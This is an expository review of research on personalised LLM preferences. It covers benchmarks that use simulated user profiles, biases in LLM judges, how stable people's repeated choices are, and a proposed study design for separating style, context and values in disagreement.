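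*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges and reward models can follow a user's values as well as their tastes. Its 18 value profiles come from real respondents to the World Values Survey and were chosen to cover many combinations on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Each profile consists of about 200 plain statements based on a respondent's survey answers, such as "God is not important in my life".

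The benchmark combines every value profile with 16 style profiles, for a total of 288 users. The style profiles cover every combination of verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. Devout users who want short, cold answers are as common as devout users who want long, warm ones, so a judge can't guess a user's values from their style.

The 24 prompts came from PRISM, and each matches a survey question. For "Do you consider family important?", one response might treat family as central to life and the other might not. GPT-4o wrote both responses and then rewrote them in the contrasting styles. The verbose versions averaged 218 words and the concise ones 49.

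The dataset contains six pairs of responses for each user, prompt and style feature. In four of them, the responses express different values, in either the same style or different styles. In the other two, they express the same values in different styles. With 288 users, 24 prompts and 4 style features, there are 165,888 pairs in total. They provide much less evidence than that many independent pairs would, because an oddity in one prompt would recur in almost 7,000 of them.

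Ghate and colleagues tested four LLM judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two trained reward models. Supplying only the values or only the style preferences raised accuracy by an average of 12 points over supplying nothing. The best judge chose the intended response about 75% of the time with the full profile, while accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant facts.

The 99% is partly due to the design, since the benchmark includes only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant facts. Because this filter ensured that the responses were clear enough to judge, the judges must have failed to find the relevant statement among 200 others, or to apply it, when accuracy dropped to 75%. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step before judging added five or six points when values were involved. These were small or inexpensive models, and current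 models may cope better with long profiles.

Without a profile, the judges favoured responses that gave little importance to God, national pride and authority. They also tended to favour cold and difficult answers. Most favoured verbose answers, although Gemini favoured concise ones.

In the most relevant test, judges chose between a response that expressed the user's values in the wrong style and one that had the right style but fitted the user's values less well. The judges received the user's full profile, with no instruction about whether to prioritise values or style. Across the six models, they favoured the right style by an average of 33 percentage points, or roughly two to one.

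The preference for style remained when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so it isn't explained by the imbalance in the full profiles, which have about 200 statements about values and only four about style. Another explanation is that the style statements describe the wanted response directly. If a user likes concise answers, a judge can pick the shorter one, but it has to work out what a user's opinion of immigration implies about two essays on border control. The judges may therefore follow the easier instruction rather than treat style as more important.

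### Why these results are about models

The paper compares models' choices with answers that follow from its own rules, so these results don't show that people care more about style than about values. For example, when style and values conflicted and the prompt set no priority, the paper counted the response that fitted the user's values as correct. The 18 survey respondents never saw the responses, and the researchers assigned style preferences to them. Three annotators checked 200 responses and found nearly all acceptable, but they judged whether each response expressed the intended value and style, not which one they would rather receive.

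The rules are also based on the assumption that people prefer responses that agree with them. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the "misaligned" response is sometimes only more neutral, for example on abortion. Americans in both parties rated unslanted political answers above slanted ones, so a real person with strong views on abortion might well choose the response the benchmark marks as wrong.

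The results cast doubt on benchmarks in which an LLM judge decides what simulated users prefer. Suppose a researcher writes profiles that contain both values and style preferences, and a judge with the average bias in EVALUESTEER labels 100 pairs where the two conflict. It will choose the preferred style about 66 times. These users will then appear to care about style twice as much as values, although that ratio came from the judge. The judge's secular leaning could also distort the labels. If it doesn't account for a religious user's beliefs and uses its own preference instead, religious and secular users will appear to agree more than their profiles imply.

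P-SOUPS largely avoids the first problem because GPT-4 received only one preference at a time. The risk is greater with detailed personas like those in *PERSONA*, where the judge has to decide which parts of a description matter and has more details it could overlook.

### Criteria that describe what a user needs

A benchmark can stay closer to real users by using their own posts. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from an existing dataset of people's posts about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with the person's earlier posts and about five criteria for a good answer, based on that person's stated needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid meeting them.

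In the paper's worked example, someone bored with their PhD asks whether to tell their supervisor. The criteria include communicating with the supervisor, comparing the proposed methods, finding a middle ground, and the effect on productivity. The preferred response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and shifting towards the field that still interests the student. The rejected one recommends a similar shift but doesn't say whether to tell the supervisor.

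These criteria depend on the student's circumstances and needs, not the student's values, and most people in the same position would probably choose the same response. Some of the other questions, especially those about society, may involve contested values. But the scoring is based on how well an answer covers each topic, not what position it takes, so two answers that reach opposite moral conclusions could receive the same score if their coverage is equally good.

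The benchmark also can't measure disagreement, because each question belongs to one user and nobody else judges the same pair of responses from a different point of view. The user who asked the question never judged the pair either. Five annotators confirmed that the preferred responses met the criteria (averaging 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5) and the rejected ones did not (about 1.5). The rejected responses also scored somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0.

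Models could often identify the preferred response without knowing anything about the user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time across the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between personal criteria and general good sense, as in the example of the supervisor. Given the actual criteria, Gemini was right about 98% to 99% of the time, though it had also written the responses from those criteria.

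A user's earlier posts can seem useful or harmful depending on the model that receives them. Adding them lowered the accuracy of standard reward models, which had not learned to use such material. Using a separate model to turn the posts into likely criteria reversed the loss and sometimes produced a gain. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of personalised reward model at two sizes and tested each in the three subject areas. Profiles improved 12 of 15 results for the larger base model (8 billion parameters) but only 5 of 15 for the smaller one (3 billion). In the lifestyle category, for example, a profile raised one of the larger models from 49% to 57% and lowered one of the smaller ones from 71% to 69%.

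### When shorter answers look like failed personalisation

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) takes 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, all from sessions in which users gave negative feedback, and pairs each with a profile of the user. The profile has seven parts: how the user tends to give feedback, age, spending power (based largely on the price of their phone), how much they use AI, life stage, region and education. A typical profile describes a well-educated, working-age adult in a major city who uses AI heavily and tends to be critical. No part covers religion, politics or morality, so a judge can use the profile to detect differences in values only by relying on stereotypes.

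Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile, and a reward model trained on users' behaviour compared the two answers. Without the profile as input, the reward model rated the personalised answer higher only 37.5% of the time. With the profile, the figure rose to 45.2%. Using a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of that rise, so part of it came from matching the answer to the right user. But the figure was still below 50%, which means that the assistants did better on average without the profile.

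Length may explain much of this. Six of the seven assistants systematically shortened their answers when given a profile. Across all seven, the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less the reward model preferred them, with a correlation of 0.96. GPT-5.5, the exception, was also the only assistant whose personalised answers won most comparisons for users of every feedback type, from 57% for those who rarely gave feedback to 72% for critical users, although it ranked sixth of the seven on overall quality.

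Suppose an assistant uses a profile to choose better examples for a retired user, but also cuts the answer by a third. If the reward model penalises the cut more than it rewards the examples, the personalised answer loses. A researcher who looks only at the win rate may conclude that the profile was useless or that users of different ages want the same content. The low ratings for written profiles in *PRISM-X* came from real people, but they are hard to interpret for the same reason.

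A correlation across seven assistants can't prove that length was the cause, because assistants that shorten their answers may also make cruder assumptions about the user. Comparing answers of equal length, with and without a profile, would help separate the two effects.

It is also uncertain whether the users would have preferred the longer answers. Excessive length was one of the three most common faults in the original sessions, and those three faults accounted for 64% of them. The assistants may have cut something useful, or the reward model may give length more weight than these users do.

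Hong and colleagues tested the reward model and 18 LLM judges on 800 pairs where real users' behaviour had indicated which response they preferred. For many of these pairs, they assumed that if a user asked for a response to be regenerated, the original was worse than its replacement. Adding a user profile improved the accuracy of all 19 models, by an average of 10.7 points, on pairs where the better response suited the user's preferred style. It slightly lowered average accuracy on pairs that depended on recognising the user's current state or underlying need.

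This is weak evidence that users differ mainly in style. The profiles described age, education and habits, which are more useful for choosing a suitable reading level than for working out what somebody needs today. Ten human annotators also identified the preferred style 81% of the time without seeing any profile. Human reviewers had helped screen the pairs, which may have raised that figure, but it suggests that many of these style preferences were widely shared or apparent from the conversation.

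### What simulated users are good for

The researchers who build these benchmarks mostly defend them as tools for comparing methods. Zollo and colleagues don't claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image collection that computer vision researchers used to make rapid progress, even though tasks such as telling apart 120 breeds of dog have little practical use. Dong and colleagues argue that a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to help researchers develop better algorithms.

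Simulated users do have an advantage, because the researcher knows exactly what each one prefers. If a method fails to learn those preferences, noise in the users' choices can't explain the failure. On P-SOUPS, Dong and colleagues found two methods that did not improve with more training data, which suggests that they can't handle users with strongly opposed preferences. This weakness would not have shown up in the summary data, whose annotators mostly agreed. Simulation also let the researchers test how methods adapt to a new user after 30, 100 or 300 choices, which would be tedious to collect from people. It can also reveal risks before real users are involved. Dong and colleagues found that training on individual preferences could reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

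The comparison with ImageNet has a weakness, though, because the users in these benchmarks are simulated. A program that learns to recognise dogs from ImageNet's photographs has learned something about real dogs, but a method that learns to satisfy a simulated user may have learned only the tendencies of the model that labelled the data.

Even the ranking of methods may change with the judge. When GPT-4 judged the results in the study by Jang and colleagues, their new method beat its closest rival in 53% of the comparisons that produced a winner. The rival won 56% when 24 crowdworkers judged, though neither margin is large.

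Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models that do well on their benchmark also produce better personalised answers. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a small assistant. An LLM judge then scored the answers against the users' criteria. The reward models' benchmark ranking correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in the first test and 0.37 in the second. Both correlations are higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with six models a correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The best reward model on the benchmark also came first in both tests, but the worst one came second.

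Persona-based benchmarks cannot show how often real users disagree, or why, even if they rank methods perfectly, because their designers choose both the amount of disagreement and its subject. Zollo and colleagues set the amount by changing α, and designers set the subject when they write instructions about tone or attach beliefs from a survey. A method's success on the unfriendly half of P-SOUPS, for example, is not evidence that any real user wants an unfriendly assistant.

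Researchers could answer more of these questions by having people choose between EVALUESTEER's responses. They could ask participants the survey questions behind the benchmark and record the styles they like, then show them the pairs in which values and style conflict. The models chose style about twice as often as values, but nobody yet knows what people would choose.

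## Whether preferences persist, and how to separate the sources

If people chose between responses that differed in both values and style, their choices would show what they preferred that day, but not whether the preference would last. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers about her mother's care may always prefer short answers, or she may be reading on a crowded bus or have pressed the wrong button. Only a lasting preference is worth storing in a user profile, but all three cases look the same in a dataset with one choice per person per prompt.

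### What a single choice leaves open

Suppose a user's liking for tables on a given day is the average user's liking, plus a lasting personal difference, plus a difference that applies only that day. If each person chooses once, the data show only how much the two differences vary in total:

total variance = lasting variance + passing variance

In the Arena choice model, users' tastes for tables have a standard deviation of 0.78 (a variance of 0.61). The votes fit equally well whether all of this variance is lasting or only a tenth of it is. If all of it is lasting, 42% of users generally prefer a response without a table. If only a tenth is, the standard deviation of lasting tastes is 0.25 and the share falls to 26%, although 42% would still prefer no table on any given day.

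Fradkin and colleagues concede this. Arena links only some votes to the same voter, mostly votes cast in one sitting, and the researchers don't use those links in their estimates. They note that repeated choices by the same users over a longer period would separate lasting tastes from passing ones.

### How often people repeat a choice

In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". The test had only 75 repeat judgements, so the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The test also counts a move to "about the same" as a mismatch, although that is a milder change than a reversal.

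Similarity judgements seem steadier than preferences. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a one-point move can turn a slight preference into a tie, but they suggest that people find it easier to say how alike two responses are than which one they like better.

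The most thorough repeat tests concern moral choices rather than AI responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the facts shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

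Three of those pairs were meant to be easy, and people gave their usual answer to them over 99% of the time. The other three were meant to divide people. On the most divisive, 53% of choices favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. Someone choosing at random ten or twenty times would give their more common answer only about 60% of the time, which is above 50% because one patient nearly always comes out ahead by chance.

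### Self-agreement as a ceiling

These results show why repeat judgements are so useful. Let p be a person's probability of choosing response A from a particular pair. Two choices by that person match with probability p² + (1 − p)². If we average this over everyone and subtract the rate at which two different people match, we get

agreement with oneself − agreement with another person = 2 × variance of p across people

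If everybody has the same p, the difference is zero and all the disagreement is noise. The more people's lasting tendencies vary, the larger the difference. On average, people therefore agree with each other no more often than they agree with themselves, provided their tendencies don't change between sessions.

On the most divisive kidney pair, two different people would agree 50% of the time, while two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time, allowing for some people being steadier than others. The 30-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. If each person had answered only once, the data would have been indistinguishable from coin tosses.

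Everyone in that study also saw the same facts in the same layout, so neither style nor missing information about the patients explains the split. Disagreement can therefore persist without either, and in this case it probably reflects values. Differing beliefs, for instance about how well an obese patient would recover, could still play a part. But the researchers chose these pairs to divide people, so the results don't show how often two AI responses would divide them.

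A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar stability among 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney choices. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair being compared, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If everyone were equally consistent, two answers from the same person to the same pair would match 68% to 89% of the time. The 68% for AI responses is at the bottom of that range.

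Some of the instability was more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that each person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which looks like a real change in how they decided. Others changed in no clear pattern. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of view but not a lapse of attention, and they acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

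The ceiling can fail if something changes everybody's judgement between sessions. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated the subjectivity of 250 texts twice. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. Perhaps both annotators had changed their understanding of the task in the same way. They had also disagreed sharply on many of these texts the first time. Selecting such texts favours unusual first scores, which later scores are unlikely to match.

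Whether there is much lasting disagreement over AI responses to explain could depend on how often people make the same choice when they judge a pair twice, a figure we don't have. In the early Anthropic data, two people agreed on about 63% of pairs. If people agree with themselves only 68% of the time, lasting differences account for just 5 of the 37 points of disagreement. If they agree with themselves 79% of the time, the top of the plausible range, lasting differences account for 16. These calculations combine data from different people and different responses, so neither result is an estimate, but they show how much the answer depends on self-agreement.

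### Preferences that form while people answer

People can give inconsistent answers because they have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a "non-attitude", a term from opinion research. People can also form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is called a "constructed preference". Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by a single PRISM annotator, and found that the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%).

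In 44 of those 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because nobody could have a firm view about the content, and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification relied largely on the content of the exchange, so it reflects the researchers' judgement about what people could reasonably care about.

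Asking a question again in the same words will not always reveal a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. That person might give the same two scores a month later, and researchers relying on a repeat test would then mistake a reaction to the wording for a settled view.

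People's explanations may not help much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person who had chosen an answer connecting Lucifer's name with the planet Venus then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although it called Lucifer a planet.

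Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that someone had no preference. The page showed only one response, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Some of their explanations also still drew on the original choice. The experiment does weaken the reasons people write after choosing as evidence of their preferences, because people can apparently give reasons for either response. Asking them to choose again would be a better test of whether they had a preference.

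People's general statements about how AI should behave appear to last longer than their particular choices. When participants in *PRISM-X* returned after 22 months, Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 47% made edits, mostly small ones, and seeing their own words probably encouraged them to agree. In the same sessions, participants rated and ranked four models after talking to them. The highest-rated model was also ranked first only 69% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Participants had only just finished the conversations, so the change of method alone was enough to alter many of their favourites.

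The most direct evidence of lasting individual preferences in that study is that the model trained on each person's own 2023 choices did slightly better than the one trained only on pooled choices. Some individual differences may have lasted nearly two years, but the gap between the models was at the edge of statistical significance.

### When few votes look like different tastes

Even a person whose tastes match everyone else's will seem unusual if we judge them by only a few votes. This affects the results of *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), which ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. Each user had cast at least 25 votes and written 59 different prompts on average. The paper compared each user's ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

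Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the rankings in two ways. With Elo ratings, which go up or down after each win or loss as in chess, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the crowd's was 0.43. With Bradley–Terry strengths, it was 0.04. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences from the crowd. But they tested the correlations against zero, and that claim requires comparing them with the correlation a user would show if they had exactly the crowd's preferences and cast the same number of votes.

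We can estimate this. With 59 votes on 20 models, each model takes part in about six comparisons. A model that truly wins half of its comparisons could easily win two or four out of six, so chance alone will shuffle the ranking. The expected correlation is roughly

√(variance of true win rates / (variance of true win rates + variance from chance))

The table shows approximate rank correlations, calculated on the assumption that every user has the same preferences and that the models' true win rates are evenly spaced.

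| Votes by the user | Comparisons per model | Win rates from 35% to 65% | Win rates from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Chance alone could easily produce the observed 0.43, even if users had the same tastes. Real differences between users would account for some of the gap if the models' true win rates were widely spread, but for none of it if the rates were close together. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that these users' preferences differed, though the calculation doesn't show that they were the same.

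The Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 is harder to explain. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that this method is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths them towards the crowd's. However, each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so nothing pulls them towards the overall ranking. Bradley–Terry estimates are unstable with so little data, because a model that won all its comparisons has no finite strength estimate. But instability alone should not erase nearly all of a relationship that appears in Elo ratings from the same votes. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the figure is not a sound basis for any claim about users.

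Differences in users' prompts can distort a user's ranking of models, as they can in PRISM, and so can random variation in the responses. When Fradkin and colleagues had models answer the same prompts five times, a response's value to the average user varied about as much between attempts as between models. A user can therefore rank a model low because it happened to give one poor answer.

Splitting each user's votes into two halves would be a better test of lasting preferences. If a ranking based on one half predicted the other half better than the crowd's ranking did, that user would have a personal preference that carried over between prompts. Even this test would have little power for users with only 25 votes.

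### Preferences that no named feature captures

Some of what people like about a response may be hard to put into words. A study of style that measures thirteen features will miss a quality that none of them describes, and a researcher might mistake that quality for a value or for noise. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this missing part is in seven fields, including coding, law, fiction and humour. It uses 2.8 million texts with records of outcomes such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances.

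They built three kinds of model to predict which texts people would favour. The simplest used only features that a program can check, such as whether a code change passes its tests. The next added criteria written in words, such as whether a story reads well aloud, which a language model scored. The third also learned directly from the texts and outcomes, so it could pick up qualities that nobody had named. The articulable share is the part of the third model's success that the second achieves:

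articulable share = (AUROC with named criteria − 0.5) / (AUROC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on a Reddit forum for short stories, the two AUROCs were 0.665 and 0.792, or 0.165 and 0.292 above chance, which gives a share of 57%. Across whole fields, named criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The researchers also estimated how much undiscovered criteria might add, based on how often each new round of searching found new ones, but the estimated addition did not close the gap.

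People could recognize some of what the named criteria left unexplained. Two annotators read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the named criteria, and they often noticed clear writing, an original idea or a surprising ending. These qualities are easy to name but hard to specify well enough for a model to score.

This result is about preferences that people share. Spangher and colleagues' equation puts both personal taste and noise in the error term, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement between people is hard to articulate. It also didn't use chatbot responses. But it suggests a problem for experiments that match responses on length, format and tone. One response may still be better written in a way that nobody listed, and readers may differ in how much they care about that.

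### A study that could separate the sources

A better study would change one source at a time and ask everyone to judge the same pairs. For the prompt about the 84-year-old mother who has fallen twice, researchers could write one response advising the user to keep her at home and another advising the user to move her into a care home. They would write each as a numbered list and as gentle prose, which gives four responses. Half of the trials would use the bare prompt, and the other half would add facts about the mother's health, her wishes and the help available nearby. Several weeks later, the same people would judge the pairs again with the order of the responses in each pair switched.

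Pairs of responses that differ in both stance and style would represent ordinary comparisons. When both responses share a style, people's choices could differ only over stance. Suppose the results were as follows, with all figures invented.

| Who agrees, and under what conditions | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people, with different styles and no context | 62% |
| Two people, with style matched | 68% |
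| Two people, with context stated | 70% |
| Two people, with style matched and context stated | 76% |
| One person and their earlier self | 85% |

The ceiling (85%) is 23 points above the ordinary rate of agreement (62%). Matching the style accounts for 6 of those points (68 − 62), and stating the context for 8 (70 − 62). The other 9 (85 − 76) are left to be explained by values and anything the study didn't measure. The 15 points between 85% and 100% are cases where people disagreed with their own earlier choices, either by mistake or because they wanted something different that day. A third judgement later on the first day would help separate these two causes, since errors should be as common after an hour as after a month. But people might remember their choices after only an hour.

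The study would have to be large. With 1,000 independent comparisons in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 4 percentage points. A study of that size could detect a 6-point effect of style, but it could not establish that context mattered more than style.

### What would change the shares

In this example, the effects of 6 and 8 points add up to the 14-point difference between 62% and 76%, but real effects might not add up this way. Suppose that changing both raised agreement to 79%. Context would then add 8 points when the styles differed but 11 when they matched (79 − 68), perhaps because readers who dislike a list pay less attention to whether its advice suits the mother. The extra 3 points would depend on both sources, so no calculation could show which one they belong to. The researchers could report them separately or split them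 equally, which would give style 7.5 points and context 9.5.

The ceiling could also change, because responses in the same style are more alike and people may choose between them less consistently. If people agreed with themselves only 80% of the time once style was matched and context stated, values and unmeasured differences could account for only 4 points, rather than 9. The repeat judgements therefore need to cover every condition, including those that give people the least basis for choosing.

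The estimate would also depend heavily on the mix of prompts. If values and unmeasured differences accounted for 16 points on moral questions and 2 on practical ones, the average would be 9 points in a study with equal numbers of each, but about 5 in a study with four practical questions for every moral one. Both figures would be correct for their own prompts, but only a sample that matched what users actually ask could estimate the share for ordinary use.

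The size of the differences between responses matters for a similar reason. Matching the lengths of two responses would hardly change agreement if they had 50 and 60 words, but might change it a great deal if they had 50 and 500. By the formula applied earlier to the Arena tastes, doubling a difference between responses quadruples its contribution to the variation in people's choices. A researcher could therefore make style or values look more important by writing more extreme responses. Using differences as large as those between real assistants' responses would reduce this problem.

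The 9 points would reflect differing beliefs and any feature of the writing that the researchers had failed to match, as well as values. A values questionnaire completed beforehand, like the one in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, would help separate these.

### What existing studies already have

Researchers have already used most parts of this design, though not together in any of the studies below.

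| Study | What it already has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | At least ten people judging the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts | Stance and style varied separately, stated context, repeat judgements |
| EVALUESTEER | Each stance written in contrasting styles | People making the choices, stated context, repeat judgements |
| Malaviya and colleagues | People judging the same responses with and without context | Matched styles, repeat judgements |
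| Boerstler and colleagues | The same people judging the same pairs in up to ten sessions | AI responses in place of patients, varied style and context |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Real users' own prompts, responses written with and without context, repeat judgements | Several people judging the same pairs |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one from a model with access to facts about them and one from the same model without those facts. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer written with the facts 39% of the time and the other 42%, and judged the rest about the same. When the researchers told the model to use personal facts wherever possible, participants preferred the answer written with them 35% of the time and the other 49%. Giving a model context evidently doesn't guarantee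 a response that suits the user better. Because each participant judged different prompts, we can't tell from this study whether context makes people agree.

Keeping participants for several weeks is difficult but possible. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 of its 1,500 participants after 22 months. In *HorizonBench* (2026), 160 people rated the same 52 general preferences in all seven surveys over 13 weeks. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three or more sessions. People who return are probably more careful than those who drop out, so their consistency may overstate everyone else's.

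The experiment by Malaviya and colleagues might be the easiest to extend. The researchers could rewrite each pair of responses in a common style, then ask the annotators to judge a sample of the pairs again a month later.
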